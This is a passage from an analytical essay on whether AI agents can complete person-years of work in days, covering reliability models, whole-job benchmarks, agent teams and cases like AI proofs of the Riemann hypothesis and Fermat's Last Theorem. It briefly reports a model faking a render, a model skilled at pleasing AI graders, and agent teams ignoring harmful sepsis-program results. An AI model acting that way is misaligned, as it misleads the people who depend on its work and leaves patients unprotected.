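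Cost could also be an obstacle, because LEAP limits what the AI may spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test from July 2026 in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had spent about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% improvement. The best agents gave better value than people on budgets up to about $3,300, which would buy 22 hours of human work, but worse value on larger budgets. The training was already highly optimised, and newer models may do better, but an AI that can complete a long task may still cost more than people.

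A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, so an AI with a one-year horizon could in principle also need a year to finish a one-year task. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look things up less often. An agent that worked day and night at five times a person's speed would finish a person-year of work in about 17 days, which would satisfy the scenario's "weeks". To finish in three days, it would have to work 28 times as fast as a person.

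## Can AI carry a long project without people?

Suppose a company asks an engineer to find out why its batteries lose capacity and design one that lasts longer, and the project takes her two years. The brief is a sentence long, so she has to decide what to measure first. Six months in, her results contradict her original theory, and she has to notice this and change the plan. Remembering why an experiment failed in March saves her time in October. She needs samples from a slow supplier and advice from a colleague who never wrote down what he knows. At the end she has to judge whether the new battery is better or only does well in her own tests.

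An AI system with near-human independence would be about as good as a person at choosing subgoals, noticing when the plan is wrong, remembering what it has learned from the work, dealing with people, and judging whether the result is good.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the OECD's four scenarios for 2030 partly by how much of this people still have to do. If progress stalls, people supply detailed prompts and background, and review the work. If it slows, they define each task clearly and check the important decisions. If it continues at its recent pace, they set directions and limits, and AI deals with other people on its own. The fastest scenario is the only one in which AI pursues broad strategic goals and revises them when circumstances change, which is close to what the engineer's project needs.

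### A constant chance of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of why AI fails at long tasks. An agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of the task, counted in the minutes a person would need. Its chance of success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/H}$$

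Here $t$ is the length of the task and $H$ is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This pattern would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task.

Under this model, an agent needs a horizon of $H = t/\log_2(1/p)$ to complete a project of length $t$ with probability $p$. The table applies this formula to a project of one person-year, starting from a horizon of 35 hours in November 2026, the middle of Todd's estimate.

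| Chance of success on 2,000 hours of work | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 35 hours | At 4 months per doubling | At 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 hours | 5.8 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 80% | 6,200 hours | 7.5 | Spring 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 90% | 13,000 hours | 8.6 | Autumn 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 99% | 138,000 hours | 11.9 | Late 2030 | Late 2033 |

An 80% chance of success therefore requires a horizon of about three person-years, and a 99% chance requires 69 person-years. At the faster pace, AI would reach even the longer horizon around LEAP's deadline, but at the slower pace it would reach neither by then.

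The model probably overestimates reliability. It implies an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.5, the gap was nearly elevenfold. With a gap that large, the figure in the 80% row would rise to about 21,000 hours, which adds seven months at the faster pace and a year at the slower one.

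### Does the risk fall as the work goes on?

Ord himself noticed that people do not fit the model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant, they would succeed on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at fixing their earlier mistakes.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant risk for AI as well. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change during a task:

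$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-(t/H)^k}$$

This is Ord's original model when $k$ is 1. If $k$ is lower, the risk falls as the task goes on, and Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

An agent with a 35-hour horizon and a constant risk of failure would have practically no chance of completing 2,000 hours of work. With $k$ at 0.6, it would succeed about once in 2,600 attempts, and with the human value, about once in 22. But a low $k$ also means many failures on short tasks, so high reliability becomes harder to reach. A 99% chance of completing those 2,000 hours of work would require a horizon of 138,000 hours at constant risk and 2.3 million hours with $k$ at 0.6. Ord warns that METR's usual curve fits about as well as Hamilton's but gives 99% horizons 20 times longer, so nobody knows how far AI is from 99% reliability.

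It is also unclear whether the risk of failure falls during a task at all. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. Suppose an agent's risk of failure stays constant during each task, but is high for some kinds of task and low for others. The agent fails most of the hard tasks even when they are short, so nearly all its successes on long tasks are on easy ones. Its success rate then levels off as tasks get longer, even though its risk never falls during any task.

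Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the risk per minute is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one attempt at a two-hour task succeeds. For five leading models in METR's original data, both attempts succeeded more often than one attempt at a task twice as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this is evidence against the risk falling during a task. The risk may rise instead, or human time may be a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. In METR's enlarged set of tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

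*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found that the risk of failure rises, and that success can collapse within 16 steps that the agent chooses itself. So Hamilton's curve gives little reason to expect an agent that has survived the first month of a project to survive the rest.

### What error correction can do

All these curves describe how often agents fail now, and they could change quickly if agents got better at catching their own mistakes. In Ord's model, an agent that learned to fix nine out of ten of the errors that now ruin its work would have a horizon ten times as long, if we ignore the time the fixes take.

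The outcome then depends on how well the agent can tell good work from bad. If the 2,000-hour project consists of 250 eight-hour pieces and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time, it has practically no chance of getting all 250 right without checks. With a perfect check after each piece, it can repeat the failures until they succeed, and it finishes after about 312 attempts. But if the check misses one faulty piece in ten, the chance that the finished project has no faults is only 0.2%. For an 80% chance, the check can miss only about one faulty piece in 280.

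That way of counting is harsh, because a fault that gets past one check may be found later. A program with a hidden bug will often crash, and someone can then fix it, but a badly chosen research question gives no such signal. METR found in 2025 that agents had become much better at adapting to mistakes but still struggled without clear feedback or when they had to seek out information. Much of the engineer's two years of work would have to be done under those conditions.

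### Tests on whole jobs

Some newer tests give AI complete pieces of paid work and ask people to judge the results. The broadest is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025), which consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took people an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index*. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

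When the index launched, the best AI system passed on 2.5% of projects, and by July 2026 the best score was 15.8%. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3% by 10 November, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, says the best score is doubling every three months, but it can double only once more without exceeding the 100% maximum.

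This is the best evidence that AI can do whole jobs without help, since nobody guides the agent once it has the brief. Even so, the best model fails on most projects. The test also leaves out much of what makes a long project hard, because it excludes work that involves talking to the client and work whose value emerges only over time. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over an entire digital profession.

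The index also complicates forecasts that extend time horizons. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compared success rates with the time each project had taken a person, and found that success did not fall as projects got longer. By contrast, in Ord's model an agent with a 50% chance of completing a 10-hour job would have a 6% chance on a 40-hour one. The kind of work mattered more than its length. Current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

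If that holds for longer projects, length alone is less of an obstacle than Ord's model implies. But a two-year project usually mixes many kinds of work and would probably include at least one that the AI cannot do, so a person would have to step in.

The Center also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge that opened the files as a client would. It adjusted the judge until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, compared with 6.25% for people, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33% for people. It must therefore have accepted at least one in nine of the results that people rejected, which makes it about as unreliable as the check in the 250-piece example. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a bathroom render, which anyone who opened the 3D model could have seen.

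The judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, and a separate AI critic helped agents improve their work. AI checks are useful, but in July they were far from good enough to keep a year-long project on track. Scores have risen so much since then that the judge may also be much better now.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for programming, which measures whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's change to it, not only whether the code works. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone to fix one problem in a real project. Hidden tests and a checklist written by the maintainers then determine whether the change works, breaks anything else and follows the project's conventions. Cognition, the company behind the test, released version 2.0 in October 2026. When Anthropic introduced Fable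 5.2 in November, it reported a score of 49.1%, the highest in its comparison.

A maintainer's standards are often unwritten, so a score near 50% suggests that AI can frequently infer what other people want. But someone has already found the problem and decided it is worth fixing. On a long project without people, AI would have to do that too.

Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work, where the AI has to find out more for itself. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a test of six models on 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the models had to gather context and use tools as employees do, and that the two best met about two-thirds of the criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports another test in November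 with newer models. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Even very capable models can misunderstand what they are asked to do. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what its user wanted. He also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This combination is bad for a project in which AI both does and checks the work.

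Running a business for a year would test all five parts of independence at once. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes a small, informal trial of this that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick has started. He told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that tells equipment sellers about planned park and water projects. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues.

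Fable chose its own subgoals here, an ability the other tests hardly measure. A launch cannot show whether Fable can find customers, notice that a price is wrong and keep the newsletter going for a year.

### Does AI need to learn on the job?

An engineer who spends a year on a battery project knows far more about batteries at the end than when she began. A language model does not learn from its work in this way, because training sets its parameters, the numbers that encode what it knows, and they normally stay fixed while people use it. During a task it can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but a new session starts from the same parameters. Researchers call the ability to keep learning from experience continual learning.

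Many people think this alone rules out long independent projects. Hobbs and colleagues expect weaknesses in continual learning to persist even if AI keeps improving at its recent pace, and they include a variant of that scenario called "Forgetful AI". Murphy and colleagues recorded doubts about reliability among LEAP's panelists, which fit this view because an agent that forgets why something failed is likely to fail at it again.

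AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* presents a test of ten broad mental abilities that puts GPT-5 roughly halfway to AGI. The essay *Continual Learning* says this average hides that AI is "at zero" on long-term memory and continual learning. It concludes that nobody can forecast when AI will acquire these abilities, because there is no trend to extrapolate.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notes that companies pay a whole industry to build exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argues that this would be pointless if models could soon learn such skills on the job. But the spending is weak evidence about 2030, because a company that expected on-the-job learning in three years would still want a model that could use Excel now.

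The usual reply is that AI can do without continual learning if it has long context windows, good notes and regular retraining. METR's results partly support this, since the 50% horizon grew from four minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years even though none of the models learned anything permanent while working. But METR's tasks rarely depend on something the agent found out weeks before.

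At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of human work, a person-year of work would take roughly 200 million to 2 billion tokens. A context window of a million tokens would hold one to ten hours of that work, so the agent would have to condense the full record into notes 1/200 to 1/2,000 as long, or search it for the right page when needed.

Compression on this scale may still be possible, because people also forget most of what they do, and most of the record would be dead ends and routine output. A feel for the work, such as an engineer's sense that a reading looks wrong, is harder to write down. Retraining a model on the project's records might supply some of it. New models also appear every few months, so a year-long AI project could switch models several times. Each new model would be better overall than the last but would have only the project's notes to work from.

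The dispute is about whether notes and context can replace learning well enough. An experiment could test this by having the same agent work on one project for months and checking whether it makes fewer mistakes of a given kind in the sixth month than in the first. A fast AI would finish the same project in less time, but it would have just as much to remember.

### Why teams of agents check less

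An AI that finished years of work in days would probably consist of many copies working together, and agents can be less careful in a team than they are alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams made up of the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

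No program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so a program that stayed within the budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients. Since 28 of the 100 had sepsis, it would miss at least half the cases, and each missed case was fatal.

One agent managed the team, and eight others each programmed their own part of the code. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other strong models and 5 or less for two weaker ones. More capable models did not always have a wider gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest one on another task.

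Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a pattern psychologists have found in bystanders who leave it to someone else to help. The agents kept to their own parts and were less likely to test the finished program. When they did see a harmful result, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's problem. Keeping to an assigned part is usually sensible, and an agent that freely rewrote other agents' work could also do damage.

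Neither a group chat nor having the agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable fix was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one programmer in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any file. This brought the teams back to the level of single agents, even in their worst runs.

Ordinary projects seldom force as stark a choice between money and lives as the experiment did, but any project split among many agents needs someone to check that the parts work together. The remedy takes little effort and is familiar from human organisations, so this weakness need not hold AI back for long. In the experiment, though, the manager agents used it only because the researchers had told them to.

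## Cases in which AI is said to have done years of work in days

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents translated a known mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. With very little human help, they did what was probably several person-years of work in 11 days. Of the well-known cases, this comes closest to meeting all three claims about amount, speed and independence. More famous results, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, needed more human direction or have no reliable estimate of how long people would have taken.

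Headlines about such cases usually compare the time the AI took with the time people would have needed. Whether the comparison is fair depends on who estimated the human time, how much people steered the AI, who checked the result and how many failed attempts came before it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that the prime numbers are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who proved it with Claude, chose the problem himself. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he called it his dream after graduating from Harvard in 2014.

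The work is usually said to have taken six weeks, a figure that Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* takes from the BBC. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the work began in earnest on 6 October 2026 and the breakthrough came on 15 November. A day later the argument also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a family of related functions.

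The six-week figure leaves out some earlier work. Alpöge's timeline, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, so he probably already had a promising idea when he began. Anthropic had also had Claude work on the hypothesis that summer. The attempt failed, but Anthropic reports that it produced a new related result, which Alpöge helped to examine.

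Alpöge and Claude divided the work roughly into strategy and technique. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics that mirrors the whole numbers. He used a method from calculus that does not work for the whole numbers themselves. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge replaced this method with transformations applied one after another, and that Claude worked out how many the proof needed. For a sum over the first $X$ whole numbers, the answer was about $\sqrt{X}$, or about a thousand for the first million.

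Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. But Alpöge acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Normally a mathematician in that position could not responsibly announce a proof, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous that Alpöge did.

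Alpöge could be confident anyway because the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled all 175,187 files. One independent checking program then accepted the proof in about 28 minutes, and another in just over three. Lean does not check whether the theorem at the top of a file is the Riemann hypothesis, so the checkers also compared it with the version in Mathlib, Lean's main public library of mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof the next day.

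The proof's length, 17 million lines, is a poor measure of the work it contains. A version posted five days later had 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that shorter version.

Nobody knows how long people would have needed to solve the problem. It was open for 167 years, but that is not the same as 167 years of work, and it is unclear how close anyone was to a solution. Hindustan Times mentions forecasts of a solution in 2035, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050.

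The closest thing to a human comparison is Alessandro Masullo's attempt to prove a still broader version without AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he had worked on it for almost 12 years and planned to spend one more. Alpöge's announcement led him to release his 940-page draft early. Twelve years is about a hundred times six weeks, but the draft is unfinished and may not work, so it cannot show how long a finished proof takes. Page 522 still has a note to state and prove the main theorems, and within about eight hours readers had reported problems they had found with AI's help.

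Alpöge's project is also incomplete. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, thinks no human yet fully understands the proof. This matters because mathematicians wanted a proof mainly for the new methods it would bring. Alpöge still intends to write a readable version, but the six weeks were enough for the hardest part of the project, establishing that the hypothesis is true.

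### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

People guided the AI much less in the work behind OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026. The release contained 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which the company sorted into 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that most of the results came from one fixed procedure. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) adds that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem, in which case nobody could correct an argument that went wrong halfway through.

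The release also gives a count of attempts, which is rare. The model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Such a list would show which kinds of problem the model still can't solve.

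OpenAI put the average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each failed attempt used as much, the true price of a published group was about

$$\frac{4{,}000 \times 3\ \text{hours}}{372} \approx 32\ \text{hours}.$$

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that finding the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Willison (2026) read this as the cost of each solution, not of all ten, and noted that OpenAI had not said how often it spent that much without finding a solution. People also helped prepare the ten manuscripts.

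The amount of human work the 372 groups represent is much harder to estimate. Some would clearly have taken years. The free group factor problem, for instance, had been open since the 1940s, and Root.cz's *OpenAI publikuje 722 článků týkajících se nevyřešených matematických problémů* mentions a mathematician who had worked on one of the conjectures for 24 years. Others may have been open only because nobody had tried them. Some questions were so specific that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them, and suspected that the model had posed them itself.

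The total is 186 person-years if an average group would have taken one mathematician six months, but only about seven if it would have taken one week. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). His sample suggests that the average group would have taken much less work than the famous problems imply.

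The quality of the checking varied too. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript because of a sign error, along with two others that relied on that manuscript, and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but expects some of the unformalised proofs to contain errors that may be serious.

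So the model can often finish original research alone, but someone has to check whether it is sound. Lean can do this with almost no effort where a formal proof exists. Elsewhere, experts have to read the manuscripts, and Infobae quotes one mathematician as saying he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

In September, the same model produced the best-known result before this release, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's solution covers the version in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and checking it took 17, a little over four days in all. On speed alone, it is the most literal match to the scenario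 among the new results discussed here.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the same problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. If they are right, people did part of the work before the 88 hours began. Even without such access, an AI company can choose when to work on a problem, and the best time is just after people have made progress on it.

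### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. Since 2024 Buzzard has led an effort to write a proof in Lean. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) described this as a five-year project. In August 2026 Claude finished a complete Lean proof in 11 days.

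Five years is about 166 times as long as 11 days, but the two projects differ. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard's team is formalising a more modern version of the proof. Its £1 million grant also commits the team to adding basic number theory to Mathlib and writing a document that helps people explore the argument. Claude's code is too rough for Mathlib and includes 106 files adapted from Buzzard's project and one other.

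The number of tokens the agents produced, about six billion, gives a second, very rough estimate of the work. At GPT-5's rate of 100,000 to a million tokens for each hour of human work on software, that corresponds to 6,000 to 60,000 hours, or 3 to 30 person-years. The true figure may be near the lower end, because people would have written a shorter proof. By either estimate, the work would still have taken person-years.

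The Next Web estimates that the run cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable Anthropic model. That is two years' pay for a researcher earning $150,000 a year, so the run probably meets LEAP's cost condition if the limit is what people would have been paid for the time they needed to do the work. If the limit is what a researcher earns in 11 days, about $4,500, the run cost far too much to meet it.

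Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that people wrote no mathematics during the run and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon. The agents decided which intermediate theorems they needed, checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, and dropped approaches that turned out to be wrong.

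The AIs overestimated how long their work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by the mathematician Barry Mazur. By the afternoon they had cut the estimate to between a few days and a week, and they finished that evening. They had expected another part of the proof, Ribet's level lowering, to take months, but they finished it by the eleventh day. If an AI's estimates for long tasks resemble the human timings it has read about, they may do little to predict how long the AI will take.

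The 11 days do not include Claude's earlier failed attempts, in which, Anthropic says, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after people moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorems and how they depend on one another, so that each agent can see what to prove next. The Next Web points out that the model had not changed. So people solved the problem of organising the project, and Claude did nearly all the other work.

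The map also served as the project's memory, which supports the view that good notes can make up for a model's inability to learn on the job. Mathematics is an unusually easy field for this, though, because theorems are stated exactly and nobody needs to remember the details of a proof once Lean has accepted it.

Lean also let the agents reliably check each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof, so errors did not build up as they would in a long project without such checks.

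Buzzard compiled the code himself and looked for signs that the agents had exploited a bug in Lean, but found none. He thought the result added nothing to mathematics, since experts were already sure that Wiles's proof was correct, but he was impressed that AI could formalise thousands of pages of research. The agents had a complete proof to follow, which a researcher working on an open question does not have.

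### Proofs about software

Programs can be checked in the same way. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Some of the properties were false until Claude fixed bugs in the code. Anthropic compares this work with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years.

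Multiplying 123 by 20 to get 2,460 person-years would be nonsense, because Claude proved narrower statements than the seL4 team did. The seL4 team proved that the entire kernel, nearly 10,000 lines of code, does what its specification requires. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error if they run as a single thread and the input stays below a set size. The library could still give wrong answers.

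The seL4 figure also includes work that nobody has to repeat. When the team published its proof in 2009, it attributed about 11 of the 20 person-years to the proof itself and most of the rest to developing methods and tools. It expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six person-years. Claude started with today's tools and what people had learned since 2009.

A fair comparison would be with experts proving the same properties of the same libraries in 2026. They would surely need much longer than Claude for 123 libraries, but no one knows how much longer. The libraries are also separate jobs, like the thousand one-day tasks, so a large total time would not show that AI can carry out one long project.

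### The weakness in HAWK

HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist attacks by quantum computers. Experts had reviewed it for two years when, in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of its keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Nobody was using HAWK yet. Its designers withdrew it the next day, which is strong evidence that the attack works.

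The scheme was open to review for two years, but the reviewers had other jobs and other candidates to examine, so that period is a poor measure of the hours anyone spent trying to break it. They also didn't find this attack, so the two years don't set an upper limit on how long people would have needed. The $100,000 would have paid a cryptographer earning $150,000 a year for eight months. It is unclear whether a good cryptographer could have found the flaw in that time.

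One researcher worked with the model throughout. Willison quotes a line from a prompt to the model, "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". The prompt contains no cryptography, but it shows someone rejecting easy findings and sending the model back to look for better ones. To work independently, the model would also have to decide for itself when a result was not good enough.

### Two cases from the laboratory sciences

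In February 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread among many species of bacteria, a question that matters for understanding antibiotic resistance. Two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was the one his team had reached after about a decade and had not yet published. The pieces of DNA take tails from different viruses that infect bacteria and use them to enter new hosts.

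Most of the decade went into work that the AI did not do. Penadés told the BBC that this work included the experiments that proved the hypothesis, though he thought having the hypothesis at the start would have saved years. The AI's two days therefore correspond to the time his team spent looking for the hypothesis, and nobody recorded that time separately.

The system also had a strong hint. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team, whose title already stated that these elements steal viral tails to spread. The AI added the idea that the tails could come from many sources rather than one. Experts had overlooked this for some time, so the addition was useful, but it was much smaller than "a decade of research in two days" suggests.

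Kosmos, which the company Edison Scientific released in November 2025, goes further by also analysing data. A person gives it a dataset and a goal, and it works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report that it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in a typical run. Scientists who had worked with the system estimated that a run of 20 steps did the equivalent of about six months of their own research.

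A count of the operations gives a lower number. If a person needs 15 minutes to read each paper and two hours for each of the 166 data analyses in an average run, the total is

$$1{,}500\times 0.25 + 166\times 2 = 707\ \text{hours},$$

or about four months of full-time work. Both estimates have the weakness of the AlphaFold figures, because no sensible researcher would read 1,500 papers for one question. A good one might reach the same conclusion after reading 50.

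Accuracy is the larger problem. Independent scientists judged 79.4% of the statements in Kosmos's reports to be accurate, but only about 58% of the statements that interpreted results. At the overall rate, a report with 25 statements would contain about five errors, and they would tend to be in the conclusions, which matter most. Finding them takes an expert and sometimes a new experiment. If checking takes three weeks, a 12-hour run becomes a three-week project, which is still several times faster than four months.

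Kosmos is now a year old, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but they would still have no equivalent of Lean to check claims about cells or materials.

### How the cases compare

The most convincing cases have a clear question, an answer that is easy to check and almost no physical work. Easy checking lets the AI discard its own failures, so a 9% success rate is adequate. In biology, though, a laboratory could need years to test ten plausible hypotheses and find the one that is right.

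| Case | Amount of work | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Probably years, but impossible to estimate | Six weeks, building on earlier results | Partial: Alpöge chose the strategy |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Anything from several to hundreds of person-years, in separate pieces | About three hours of computing per result | High for each result; people sort good from bad |
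| Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean | Roughly 3 to 30 person-years | 11 days | High, after people had reorganised the project |
| 123 software libraries | Probably years in total, in separate pieces | Faster than people, by an unknown factor | Claude wrote the proofs; how much people steered is unclear |
| HAWK | Unknown | 60 hours | Partial: one researcher worked with the model |
| AI co-scientist | One step of a ten-year project | Two days for that step | Low: people supplied the question, a key paper and the experiments |
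| Kosmos | About four to six months per run | Up to 12 hours, plus checking | High during the run; people find the errors |

The cases are also selected for success, because companies decide which results to announce. Apart from OpenAI's 4,000 problems, they have published little about how often similar attempts fail. One proof of the Riemann hypothesis is enough to show that AI can do such work at all, but the scenario requires AI to do it about as reliably as professionals, which is hard to judge without failure rates.

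The best-supported claim is that AI works quickly. In mathematics, it has now also done years' worth of work with little human guidance. People would have to make and test the cancer cures and energy-storage materials in LEAP's rapid scenario before anyone knew whether the AI was right.

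## Will the parts AI cannot speed up set the pace?

Projects that depend on laboratories, factories or patients involve waiting that will probably prevent AI from finishing years of work in days. AI could often still finish that work in months. Mathematics and some software projects involve so little waiting that finishing in days remains possible.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to projects. Suppose a project takes time $T$ and AI makes a share $s$ of it go $k$ times as fast. The untouched part still takes $(1-s)T$ and the faster part takes $sT/k$, so the speed-up for the whole project is

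$$\frac{T}{(1-s)T+sT/k}=\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}.$$

If AI speeds up 90% of the work in a five-year project a thousandfold, those four and a half years of work shrink to less than two days, but the remaining tenth still takes six months. The whole project goes 9.9 times faster, and even an infinitely fast AI could raise that only to 10.

For a five-year project to finish in five days, the waiting that AI cannot shorten must make up less than 0.3% of the original schedule. At a thousandfold speed-up the limit is tighter, because the accelerated work takes nearly two of the five days.

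| Share of the time AI cannot speed up | Speed-up if the rest goes 1,000 times as fast | Time for a five-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.5 years |
| 10% | 9.9 | 6 months |
| 5% | 20 | 3 months |
| 1% | 91 | 20 days |
| 0.17% | 365 | 5 days |

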